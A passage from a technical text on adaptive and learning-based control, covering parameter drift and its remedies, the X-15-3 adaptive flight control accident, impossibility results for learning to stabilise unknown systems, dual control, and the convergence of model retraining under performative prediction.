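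The test plant consisted of 2/(s + 1), which the controller's model could represent, in series with an unmodelled part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The reference model was 3/(s + 3). The control was u = k_r·r + k_y·y, and the controller learned both gains. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the closed loop with fixed gains is stable only while k_y is between −17.03 and 0.5.

The simulated system became unstable with the command 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) but settled with 0.3 + 2.0·sin(8t). Averaging explains the difference. At any single frequency, one pair of gains makes the plant's response match the reference model exactly. If we ignore the small constant part of the command, the learner comes to rest at those gains.

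| Frequency of command (radians per second) | Matching k_r | Matching k_y | Stable if held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | −1.26 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.28 | −5.11 | Yes |
| 16.1 | about 0 | −17.0 | On the limit |
| 20 | −0.92 | −25.7 | No |

At 16.1 radians per second, the unmodelled part delays the plant's response by half a cycle, and the best-fitting gains put the system on the edge of instability. Åström's averaging analysis of a similar plant, described in the previous section, leads to the same practical conclusion that adaptation works if the command's energy lies at frequencies where the model is accurate. A designer can usually arrange that.

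Rohrs and colleagues accepted that limits on the command would solve this part of the problem. They worried more about disturbances, which the designer can't choose. Any persistent disturbance, even a constant one, leaves a persistent error, and the gain drifts. In one of their runs, the command was zero and the sensor read slightly high. The output appeared to settle, but k_y kept growing in size until the loop became unstable. They also reported that low-pass filters did not help, since filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which trouble began.

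The paper stresses that the disturbances were tiny, at a few millionths of a unit, but these printed sizes are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With no command, a constant sensor error d and the paper's adaptation gain of 1, the size of k_y grows at the rate d²/(1 − 2k_y)². Starting from the paper's initial value of −0.65, k_y reaches the limit after about 7,200/d² seconds. That is 13 minutes for d = 3 but around 25 million years for the printed value of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so one of the printed settings is probably wrong. The mechanism is still real, and it is a concern for a controller that runs for years with moderate sensor errors, because the time to failure grows with the inverse square of the disturbance.

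The paper concludes that engineers could not use any of these algorithms with confidence in a practical design. Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and places it among failures that have both explanations and remedies. Anderson's view seems fairer, since the failures in the simulations come from update rules that integrate every error indefinitely, and designers can change that feature. Engineers can also easily monitor for the warning sign, which is a parameter that keeps moving after the error has stopped shrinking.

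### Stopping the drift, and what it costs

Three modifications of the update rule limit drift, and the one-gain controller with lags shows the price of each.

Using projection to cap the gain at 6 would keep the controller safe for a = 3, however long the vibration lasted. But choosing the cap requires knowledge of the plant, which the adaptation was meant to replace. If a rises to 3.5, the stable range shrinks to between 3.5 and 5.6, and the same cap permits gains above 5.6, which destabilise the plant.

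**Leakage**, the pull towards zero added to this rule earlier, needs no cap and lets the gain recover after a disturbance has pushed it too high. But while the error stays small, the controller gradually loses the gain it has learned. With γ = 1, σ = 0.01 and almost no error, a gain of 4 falls to 3 in 29 seconds. This plant is unstable at gains below 3, so the error must grow again before the rule raises the gain. Leakage can therefore cause small bursts of its own.

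**A dead zone** switches learning off while the error is small enough for disturbances to have caused it. A constant disturbance w on the plant leaves a steady error of w/(k − 3), where k is the gain. If the dead zone extends 0.2 either side of zero, learning stops once the gain reaches 3 + 5w. For w = 0.5 that is 5.5, which is safe. With the dead zone, the controller doesn't adapt to bring the error below 0.2, even when it could. The protection also fails if the disturbance is larger than the designer allowed for. With w = 1, learning would continue until the gain reached 8.

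Adding excitation also reduces drift. A strong command at low frequencies keeps pulling the gains towards values that suit the plant, so a weak disturbance can move them only slightly. Designers often combine these methods, for example by using a dead zone for ordinary noise and a projection in case the noise is larger than expected. As in the earlier proof with a leak, the guarantee is only ultimate boundedness, with a bound that depends on the disturbance.

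### A model that holds only for the current controller

Many adaptive systems fit a model to recent data and then design a new controller from it. Anderson warns that a fitted model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so the change of controller that the algorithm recommends may itself cause instability. Two simple plants show why:

G₁ = 1/(s + 1) and G₂ = 1/((s + 1)(0.03s + 1)²).

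If the input steps from 0 to 1 with no feedback, both outputs rise to 1 over a few seconds and never differ by more than about 0.053. An engineer with slightly noisy data would have trouble telling them apart and would reasonably choose the simpler model, G₁. With a feedback gain of 100, G₁ is stable and its errors decay in about a hundredth of a second. G₂ is stable only up to a gain of about 71, so at 100 it oscillates with swings that double in size every 0.28 seconds.

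Plants can also behave very differently without feedback and almost identically with it. After a step input, 1/(s + 1) levels off while 1/s rises forever, but under feedback with a gain of 100 their errors decay at rates of 101 and 100. Either model would therefore be good enough for designing a high-gain controller, even though the open-loop data would make one look wrong. G₁, by contrast, would have failed badly as a model if the plant was really G₂.

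More data from the same controller doesn't solve this, because gentle operation barely excites the fast lags, while high gain amplifies their effect. A model's small prediction error under the old controller is therefore weak evidence about its error under the new one. The warning sign is a jump in prediction error after the controller changes. Engineers usually address this by changing the gain in small steps and refitting the model after each. Starting from a gain of 50, an engineer would see the lightly damped ringing in G₂ well before reaching 71. Small steps make adaptation slower, and a later section covers how to decide which changes are safe.

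### When the controls cannot keep up: the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up while descending from about 266,000 feet, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident that killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

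That system, the Honeywell MH-96, had no stability proof. A control loop begins to oscillate at a predictable frequency as its gain approaches the stability limit, and the MH-96 relied on this. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that a "gain changer" raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset level. The method needed no measurements of air speed or density, but it assumed that the oscillation would be visible whenever the gain was too high and that the control surfaces could follow their commands.

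Neither assumption always held. In thin air the control surfaces had almost no effect, so the gain climbed to its maximum. During re-entry the surfaces quickly regained their effect, but slack in the mechanical linkages hid the oscillation, and the gain stayed above the critical value for a while. A large command from the pilot could also saturate the electronics and mask the signal that the gain changer monitored, so the gain rose when it should have fallen.

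The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees a second. If the loop became unstable at high gain, the oscillation grew until it reached this limit and then sustained itself. Because these surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, an oscillation in pitch could use up all the available movement and leave nothing for roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

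These were clear warning signs, but they appeared in an otherwise good record. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA judged it superior to the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. Most of the time its gain was not close to the critical value, and pilots usually didn't notice when it was. The 64 successful flights showed that the system worked under their conditions, but they were much weaker evidence that it would work in a re-entry that began with a spin.

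The last flight's problems began with an electrical fault, according to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of the equipment because it did not count as critical to the flight. Computer and instrument warning lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance.

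The pilot's situation made the fault harder to detect. The main attitude display had a normal mode and a precision tracking mode that pilots used only occasionally. Adams switched to the precision mode, but his later control inputs suggest that he was reading the display as if it were in the normal mode. By then the aircraft had been drifting in yaw for some time. Controllers had seen erratic data and heard about the warning lights, and one had reported a control problem. The flight controller still kept telling Adams that he looked "real good", the last time 36 seconds before Adams radioed that he was in a spin.

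The adaptive gains did the most damage after that. The aircraft came out of the spin after three revolutions and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues attribute its destruction to the loads from this oscillation. They think Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the thrusters, as the procedure required. He was under an extremely high workload and seems to have forgotten.

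Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role. They had no recorded flight data, so they simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting at 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak, and went into a spin with the gains in a limit cycle. Dydek's explanation, in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), is that undamped oscillations kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly.

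The simulated flight is strikingly similar to the real one, but the simulated fault differs from the one described in NASA's later review. In the review, the electrical disturbance was intermittent and ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin, and no control surface suffered a lasting loss. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre and the recovery from the spin. It therefore shows only that a damaged surface and an MH-96 could together have produced a similar flight path, not that they did.

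The original accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) instead traces his decisions to the electrical, flight control and instrument failures. On the available evidence, the adaptive controller probably didn't start the accident, but it made the accident fatal after the aircraft had survived the spin.

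Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with an adaptive controller that has a stability proof, and it completed the same manoeuvre despite the same fault. When a control surface saturates, meaning it reaches its limit, the new controller calculates how much of the tracking error this causes, subtracts that amount, and learns only from the rest. Without this step, the update rule would keep changing its parameters in response to an error that no parameter could correct.

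They conclude that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The evidence for this is thin. The simulated fault was a fixed loss of effectiveness, which the new controller's equations include, so the test stayed within the proof's assumptions. It did not include arcing, false instrument readings or a pilot misreading a display. The equations also limit how far a control surface can move but not how fast, and NASA found that the limit on how fast the surfaces could move sustained the MH-96's oscillations.

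## Checking whether safe learning is possible at all

The failures in the previous section could be fixed, but in some environments no update rule is safe, because the state becomes dangerous before the learner has enough data to work out how to control it.

In the system x′ = ax + bu + w, the designer knows a, and knows that b is either 1 or −1 but not which. A push in the wrong direction drives x further from zero, so the controller has to learn the sign of b. Suppose x starts at 1 and must stay below 10, the disturbance w has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the controller makes test pushes of size 0.05. It then needs about 16 readings to be 97% sure of the sign. With a = 1.1, the state takes about 24 steps to reach the limit, so the controller has time to learn. With a = 1.5 it takes about six, which is too few for pushes of 0.05 but enough for pushes of 0.1, which need only four readings.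 But stronger pushes are not always available, and what the controller learns in one state may be of little use in the next.

### How much uncertainty feedback can handle

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked what the best possible controller could do if it knew almost nothing about its environment. Their systems obey

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

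where f is an unknown function and the disturbance w stays within some unknown bound. They measure the uncertainty by a number L, roughly the steepest slope that f can have over long distances. Formally, the measure of f is the limit, as α goes to infinity, of the largest value of

|f(x) − f(y)| / (|x − y| + α).

Because of the α, jumps of bounded size do not affect the measure. If f can be any function whose measure is at most L, a controller that keeps y bounded in every case exists if and only if L < 3/2 + √2, or about 2.914.

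To prove that control is possible below the threshold, Xie and Guo use a nearest-neighbour controller. It estimates f at the current state from the response at the closest state visited before, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Suppose the current state lies a distance d outside the earlier range. Leaving aside a constant for noise and jumps, the estimate is wrong by at most Ld. If the range now has width W, the next state can land outside it by at most Ld − W/2. Since W is the sum of all the excursions so far, the worst case follows

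d(t+1) = (L + ½)·d(t) − L·d(t−1).

The solutions oscillate if (L + ½)² < 4L, which for slopes above 0.09 means L < 2.914. An oscillating d has to reach zero, and the state then lands inside territory the controller has already explored. Above the threshold, each excursion can be larger than the last:

| Excursion | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 12.6 |
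| 5 | Lands inside the range | 26.9 |

The impossibility proof uses the same recursion to construct a function on which the controller fails. At a state outside the visited range, f could take any value in an interval 2Ld wide without breaking the slope limit. Whatever input the controller applies, one end of that interval puts the next state at least Ld − W/2 outside the range. Xie and Guo choose that end at every step and join the resulting points with straight lines to form the function.

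Most of the theorem's conditions favour the controller. It measures the state exactly, stores every reading and can apply a control input of any size. One unit of control is known to move the state by one unit, and the function f never changes. The impossibility result therefore also covers any class of systems that includes these.

Above the threshold, the theorem applies to the class of functions as a whole, so a particular system with a slope of 5 can still be easy to control if the designer knows f. The proof also tailors f to a controller that follows a fixed rule, so it does not directly cover controllers that make random choices. Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that the state stays bounded. At L = 2.9, some functions would drive the nearest-neighbour controller's excursions to more than a hundred billion times the first one before they turned back.

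Prior knowledge raises the threshold. If the designer knows that f(−x) = f(x), each reading reveals f at two points, and the threshold rises to 4. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* describes a case with much more prior knowledge, where f(y) = θg(y) and the designer knows g but not the number θ. If g grows like yᵇ, ordinary least-squares learning stabilises the system when b < 4, but every controller has some chance of losing control when b ≥ 4. Noise leaves an error in the estimate of θ, and a steep enough g amplifies that error faster than new readings shrink it.

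Having more variables lowers the limit. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that a slope threshold exists in every dimension, and that at or above it every controller fails on some function, even without disturbances. The threshold is at least 1.4 for two variables, below 1.141 for 100 and below 1.02 for 1,000. A system with a slope below 1 stays bounded without control. So in high dimensions, a controller given only a slope limit can handle slopes only slightly above those that need no control.

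### Unknown linear systems

Designers usually know more than a slope limit. Many assume a linear system, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where x is a list of d numbers and A and B are unknown matrices. Learning can take too long even under this assumption.

Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, study a controller that starts without a stabilising controller, a simulator or any way to reset the system. Their hard case has no noise, and the control acts directly on every variable, so a controller that knew A, the matrix that determines how the state evolves, could cancel the motion at once. But A is random, and each step reveals what it does in at most two new directions, those of the state and of the control. With d variables, at least three-quarters of the directions remain unexplored after d/8 steps, and the squared length of the part of the state in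 unexplored directions has at least doubled at nearly every step. With 800 variables, the squared length of the state almost certainly grows from 1 to at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, in 100 steps.

This system is extreme, since about 97% of its modes (independent patterns of motion) are unstable and the fastest grow about sixfold per step. Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm that eventually learns to control such systems if the designer supplies bounds on A and B and on how easily the control can steer the state. While the algorithm learns, its test inputs grow exponentially, and the state can too. The algorithm's average regret still goes to zero, which is another reason not to use low regret as a safety requirement.

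*Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) describes hard cases in which nothing grows exponentially. The control enters at one end of a chain of variables, and each link passes on a fraction μ of what it receives. The variable at the far end never returns to zero by itself, and the sign of the last link is unknown. A gain with the wrong sign makes the system unstable, but a test input is too faint to stand out from the noise when it reaches the far end. With μ = 0.5 and test inputs of average squared size 1, determining the sign with 95% confidence requires at least 250,000 readings for 10 variables and 260 billion for 20. Stronger inputs reduce the number of readings, but *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) shows that in such systems the inputs may then have to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

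In that example, noise enters only at the far end of the chain. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, let noise reach every variable, which makes the system easier to identify, but the number of readings needed to stabilise it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. They construct pairs of nearly identical systems in which no single linear gain can stabilise both. For example, two systems with 10 variables can differ by only 0.002 in one entry of B. If noise and inputs are equally strong, choosing the right gain with 95% confidence takes about a million readings. One mode in these systems triples at every step, so without some other means of control, the experiment would end long before enough readings were collected.

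| Hard case | What the controller may know | What it must learn | Worst-case price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Guo | Slope limit and effect of the control | The function f | Unbounded state if L ≥ 2.914 |
| Chen and Hazan | Effect of the control; no noise | The matrix A | State grows exponentially with dimension |
| Tsiamis and colleagues | Everything except one sign | That sign | Readings grow exponentially with the chain's length |
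| Zeng and colleagues | Everything except one entry of B | That entry | Readings grow exponentially with dimension |

The number of unstable modes is a better warning sign that a system will be hard to stabilize than the number of variables, because a large system can be manageable if most of it is stable. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) gives a method for which the amount of data needed depends on the number of unstable modes, not the total dimension. The controller must work whatever the unlearned stable part turns out to be. In *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025), the amount of data needed to find the unstable directions grows only with the logarithm of the dimension, but it increases sharply if a mode is barely unstable.

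### Steering and finding out

The controller's own actions partly determine how fast data can arrive. In the 1960s, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum developed the idea of dual control, in which each action both steers the system and reveals something about it. His paper *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) describes a controller that combines trial actions with directing ones. The aims of steering and learning conflict, and Annaswamy and Fradkov note that too much emphasis on either spoils the other.

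A two-step example shows the conflict. Let x′ = 2x + bu + w, where b is 1 or −1 with equal probability and w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The state x starts at 0.5 and must stay between −3 and 3.

With a first control of 0.5, the next state lies between 0.5 and 2.5 if b = 1, and between −0.5 and 1.5 if b = −1. Half the time, the next state lands where these ranges overlap, and the controller learns nothing about the sign of b. With a first control of 1, the ranges don't overlap, so the controller always learns the sign from the next state. It can then choose a second control that cancels 2x, leaving only w. If the sign is still unknown, any second control is as likely to hurt as to help, so the best choice is zero.

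| First control | Chance of learning the sign | Mean squared state, step 1 | Mean squared state, step 2 | Largest possible state, step 1 | Largest possible state, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.33 | 5.67 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.58 | 2.50 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.33 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A controller that looks one step ahead chooses zero, because that gives the smallest error at step 1. Over both steps the best choice is 1, with a total of 2.67 against 7.00. It is also the only one of the three choices that guarantees staying within the limit at both steps, although it makes the first step riskier.

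From a starting point beyond 0.5, no choice is safe. A push of 1 could break the limit immediately. A smaller push could leave the state past 1 with the sign still unknown, and then even doing nothing could break the limit at the next step. The safe region therefore runs from −0.5 to 0.5 while the sign is unknown, and from −3 to 3 once the controller knows it. Waiting is unsafe even from 0, because the disturbance alone can carry the state to nearly 1 in one step.

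Caution can also switch learning off when the controller has a rough estimate of b. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) compares two control laws for this kind of system. The naive law treats the best estimate of b as exact, while the cautious law reduces the control as the uncertainty grows. Suppose x = 1, the estimate of b is 0.5 with a variance of 4, and the noise has variance 1. The naive law applies −4, which cuts the variance to 0.06 but sends the state to about −8 if b is really 2.5. The cautious law applies −0.24, which cuts the variance only to 3.3 and lets the state nearly double if b is really 0.5. Greater uncertainty weakens the control, and weaker control produces less information. Engineers call this loop the turn-off phenomenon. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) describes cautious control as unsuitable for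 general time-varying systems for this reason.

An ideal dual controller would plan its actions by taking into account what it will learn from each one. This is rarely practical, for two reasons. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe finding the right mix of learning and control as a huge challenge, and the state of the problem becomes a whole probability distribution over states and parameters. Klenske and Hennig report that even with one variable, a Gaussian belief and two steps, the problem has no closed-form solution.

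*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) obtains a guarantee by assuming more. The designer knows A and has upper and lower limits on the size of B, but may not know its sign. If A is unstable, no linear controller with fixed gains can stabilise every such system. Rantzer's controller adds a random push when its data are insufficient, and otherwise acts on its estimate. In a simulation with one mode growing by 10% a step, the controller waited three steps, randomised once and quickly learned B. The guarantee limits the expected total of the squared states and inputs to a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance, which is weaker than guaranteeing that no single run will cross a safety limit.

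### A test before deployment

The designer can begin by listing every version of the environment consistent with the evidence, then look for one fixed controller that keeps all of them within the limit. For x′ = ax + bu with a above 1 and b positive, a single gain stabilises every candidate only if the largest possible b is less than (a + 1)/(a − 1) times the smallest. This upper bound on the ratio is 3 for a = 2 and 21 for a = 1.1. If the sign of b is unknown, no such gain exists.

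Staying within the safety limit can require more precise knowledge of b than stability does. With a = 2, disturbances of up to 1 and a limit of 3, the designer must know b to within a factor of two. If b lies between 0.5 and 1, the control u = −(8/3)x shrinks the error to at most ⅔ of its size. An error within 3 therefore shrinks to at most 2, and the disturbance adds at most 1, so the error stays within the limit. Test pushes would use up some of this margin, so a designer who needs them for persistent excitation must know b more precisely or accept a wider limit.

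A fixed controller of this kind is the fallback that gives the learner time to learn. Doing nothing does this only if the environment is stable by itself.

If no fixed controller works, the designer can check whether a test push would distinguish the candidates before any of them could reach the limit, as in the two-step example. If it would not, the designer has to get the missing fact from a bench test or a simulator, or change the system, for example by updating the control more often. For dx/dt = f(x) + u, with |f(x)| at most L|x| plus a constant, Guo reports that a stabilising controller exists if L times the interval between updates is below about 1.39, and that none exists if this product is above 7.53. If L is 10 per second, a controller can stabilise the system with updates every 0.13 seconds, but not with updates every 0.8 seconds.

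Even with a safe fallback, learning to perform well may take a long time. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that for some linear systems, any learner's regret grows exponentially with the system's dimension, even if the learner starts with a stabilising controller. The fallback may therefore have to run much longer than the designer planned.

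## Retraining when people respond to the model

The controllers in the previous section had to disturb their environment to learn about it. A model that predicts human behaviour changes its environment whenever someone acts on a prediction, and the developer then trains the next model on people's reactions. The theory of performative prediction, introduced in the first section, describes this loop. It replaces the environment's equations with the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ.

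### Stable models and optimal models

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that results from deploying it, so its parameters affect the risk through both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. Finding an optimal model requires evaluating each candidate on the data that deploying that candidate would produce.

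Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same example can describe the bank from the first section, whose interest rates follow its predictions and affect defaults. The bank has two groups of borrowers, X = 1 and X = −1, and predicts their chance of default as ½ + θX. Their actual chance is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, where μ is the real difference in risk and ε is the strength of the bank's influence. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2, and the loss is squared error.

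Retraining sets the next θ to 0.2 + 0.2θ, which matches the default rates in the latest data. Starting from θ = 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and the values converge to 0.25. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3.

| θ | Predicted default rate, X = 1 | Actual rate | Loss from wrong predictions | Loss from chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
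| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.0400 | 0.2100 | 0.2500 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1/3 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The stable model predicts the default rates exactly. The optimal model overstates the risk of the X = 1 group by almost 7 percentage points, but its loss is lower because its predictions push that group further towards default and the other group further away, which makes both groups easier to predict.

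A developer can lower performative risk by fitting the current data better or by changing the data so that it is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. On the data that the stable model produces, θ = 1/3 has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 worse than the stable model's, but deploying it changes the data and lowers its loss by 0.0111. A developer who minimises performative risk therefore selects for models that make people more predictable, even if this means more defaults.

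### When retraining settles

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges to a stable model. It uses three constants.

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves per unit change in θ. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
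- The smoothness β limits how much the loss's gradient in θ changes per unit change in the data or in θ.
- The strong convexity γ (not a learning rate here) is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards in θ. At a distance s from the best model, the gradient is at least γs.

The proof starts from two models, θ and φ, a distance r apart. Retraining turns them into G(θ) and G(φ). The data from the two deployments differ by at most εr, so at any given model, the average gradients on the two sets of data differ by at most βεr. Now evaluate both gradients at G(φ). The gradient on φ's data is zero there, because G(φ) minimises the loss on those data. The gradient on θ's data is therefore at most βεr. But strong convexity makes it at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ). Combining the two limits gives

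distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ)·r.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, every retraining brings any two models closer together. There is then exactly one stable model, and the distance to it is a Lyapunov function for the retraining loop. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so ρ = ε = 0.2, and the distance to the stable model, 0.25, shrinks fivefold each round. With ρ = 0.9, cutting the distance to a tenth could take 22 rounds, or almost two years of monthly retraining.

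Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does.

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can oscillate forever even when the model barely affects the outcome. Let the loss be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be y = εθ, with ε positive. If θ is positive, y is positive too, so retraining chooses θ = −1. This makes y negative, so the next retraining chooses θ = 1. Because the loss has no curvature in θ, even a small y sends θ to an extreme, and the models alternate between −1 and 1 for every positive ε.

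If the loss isn't smooth, a kink in it can also keep retraining from converging. In the paper's example, the loss combines a steep term that stops falling beyond a certain point with a mild pull towards θ = 1. With ε = 0.1, retraining from θ = 2 gives θ = −5, and retraining again gives θ = 2.

Repeated retraining can diverge when outcomes are too sensitive to the model's parameter θ. Suppose the loss is (y − θ)² and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, where ε is the sensitivity. At ε = 1, θ rises by 1 each round and no stable model exists. At ε = 1.5, a stable model exists at θ = −2, but retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, moving further from −2 each round.

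In the last case, as in the traffic example with c above 1, smaller updates only slow the divergence. If the outcome is instead 1 − 1.5θ, full retraining overshoots by more each round, but moving halfway to the retrained model each time converges. The theorem does not distinguish these cases because ε measures the size of the response but not its direction.

To test the theorem on a more realistic problem, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model on 18,357 borrowers from a public dataset. Borrowers adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and diverged when they were large. The theorem's condition held only at the weakest response tested, ε = 0.01, so the condition, though sufficient, can be much stricter than necessary. Because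 the simulation assumed how borrowers respond, it doesn't provide an estimate of ε for real borrowers.

The condition is also hard to apply to neural networks, because different weights can produce the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) deals with this by defining the distribution map in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This definition is also more natural, because people usually see only the predictions.

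### How much worse a stable model can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how much the loss changes per unit change in the data. In the coin example, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound is small when people respond weakly and the loss can't change steeply. Squared error on unbounded outcomes has no finite L, and the distance can then be large.

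Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show this for models that affect the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Suppose a published forecast θ leads to outcomes with mean 2 + 0.5θ and standard deviation 1 + 0.5θ. Each retraining sets the forecast to the latest mean, and the forecast converges to 4. It is then right on average, but the standard deviation is 3, so the mean squared error is 9. A forecast of 1 would be 1.5 too low on average, but the standard deviation would fall to 1.5, and the mean squared error would be 4.5. Here ρ is at most 0.71, so the convergence theorem applies, but retraining converges to a model with twice the lowest achievable loss.

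Retraining doesn't find the better forecast because, on any fixed set of data, the spread looks like noise that no model could remove. Steering would probably benefit people in this example because it makes outcomes less volatile. Whether steering is harmful depends on what it does to the outcome, and the loss doesn't measure that.

Kabra and Patel propose a penalty on large parameters. With their loss, which is half the squared error, adding 0.75θ² moves the point where retraining settles from 4 to 1. But the right penalty depends on how both the mean and the spread respond to the forecast, which the developer usually doesn't know. And if the best forecast is on the other side of zero from the stable one, their formula gives a negative penalty, and no penalty that shrinks θ can reach the optimum.

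They also show that retraining on a fixed number of samples never fully settles. If the average outcome rises by 0.9 per unit of θ, and each round uses 100 samples with variance 1, the model keeps varying around the stable point with a variance of about 0.053, compared with 0.01 without feedback. The sampling error in one model affects the next model's data, so errors accumulate. Increasing the number of samples each round fixes this, as does a growing penalty on changing the model. But with a growing penalty, as with the shrinking step sizes described earlier, the model eventually stops adapting to real change.

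### When no single model is stable

Many institutions act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. Schools, for example, often give extra support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin that graduation rates jump at such a cutoff. With a threshold, a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data, so no finite ε bounds the response.

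Perdomo and colleagues reduce this to a single prediction θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. In the school version, every student gets support and graduates if θ is below ½, and otherwise no one gets support or graduates. No model is stable, because a prediction below ½ makes 1 the best fit and any other prediction makes 0 the best fit. The table compares retraining on the latest outcome with retraining on all outcomes so far.

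| Round | Trained on latest outcome | Outcome | Trained on all outcomes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |

The first learner alternates forever and has the maximum loss of 1 in every round. The second learner approaches ½, and its loss per round approaches ¼. Its outcomes still alternate, so no individual model is stable, although the models are stable when taken together.

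Suppose the school picks a model at random for each student, with equal chances of one that predicts 0.49 and one that predicts 0.51. Half the outcomes are then 1 and half are 0, and the average loss is 0.2601. The best single prediction for those outcomes is ½, with a loss of 0.25. Switching to it would seem to reduce the loss by only about 0.01, and this apparent gain shrinks to zero as the two models' predictions approach ½. Farina and Perdomo call such a mixture performatively stable because no single model would have done noticeably better on the pooled data that its models produce.

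The main theorem is that any no-regret learner produces a stable mixture of models, for every distribution map. A no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even if an opponent picks each data point after seeing the current model, so it also holds when people respond to the model. After T rounds, the learner's average loss exceeds the best fixed model's by at most its regret divided by T. The mixture uses one of the T models at random for each new prediction. Its expected data are the same as the average over the T rounds, because the sampling noise has zero mean, so the mixture is stable to within regret/T.

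For predictions between 0 and 1 with squared loss, the bound for ordinary online gradient descent is 3/√T, which falls to 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. With step sizes that exploit the strong convexity of the loss, the bound is (1 + ln T)/T, which falls to 0.03 after about 210 rounds.

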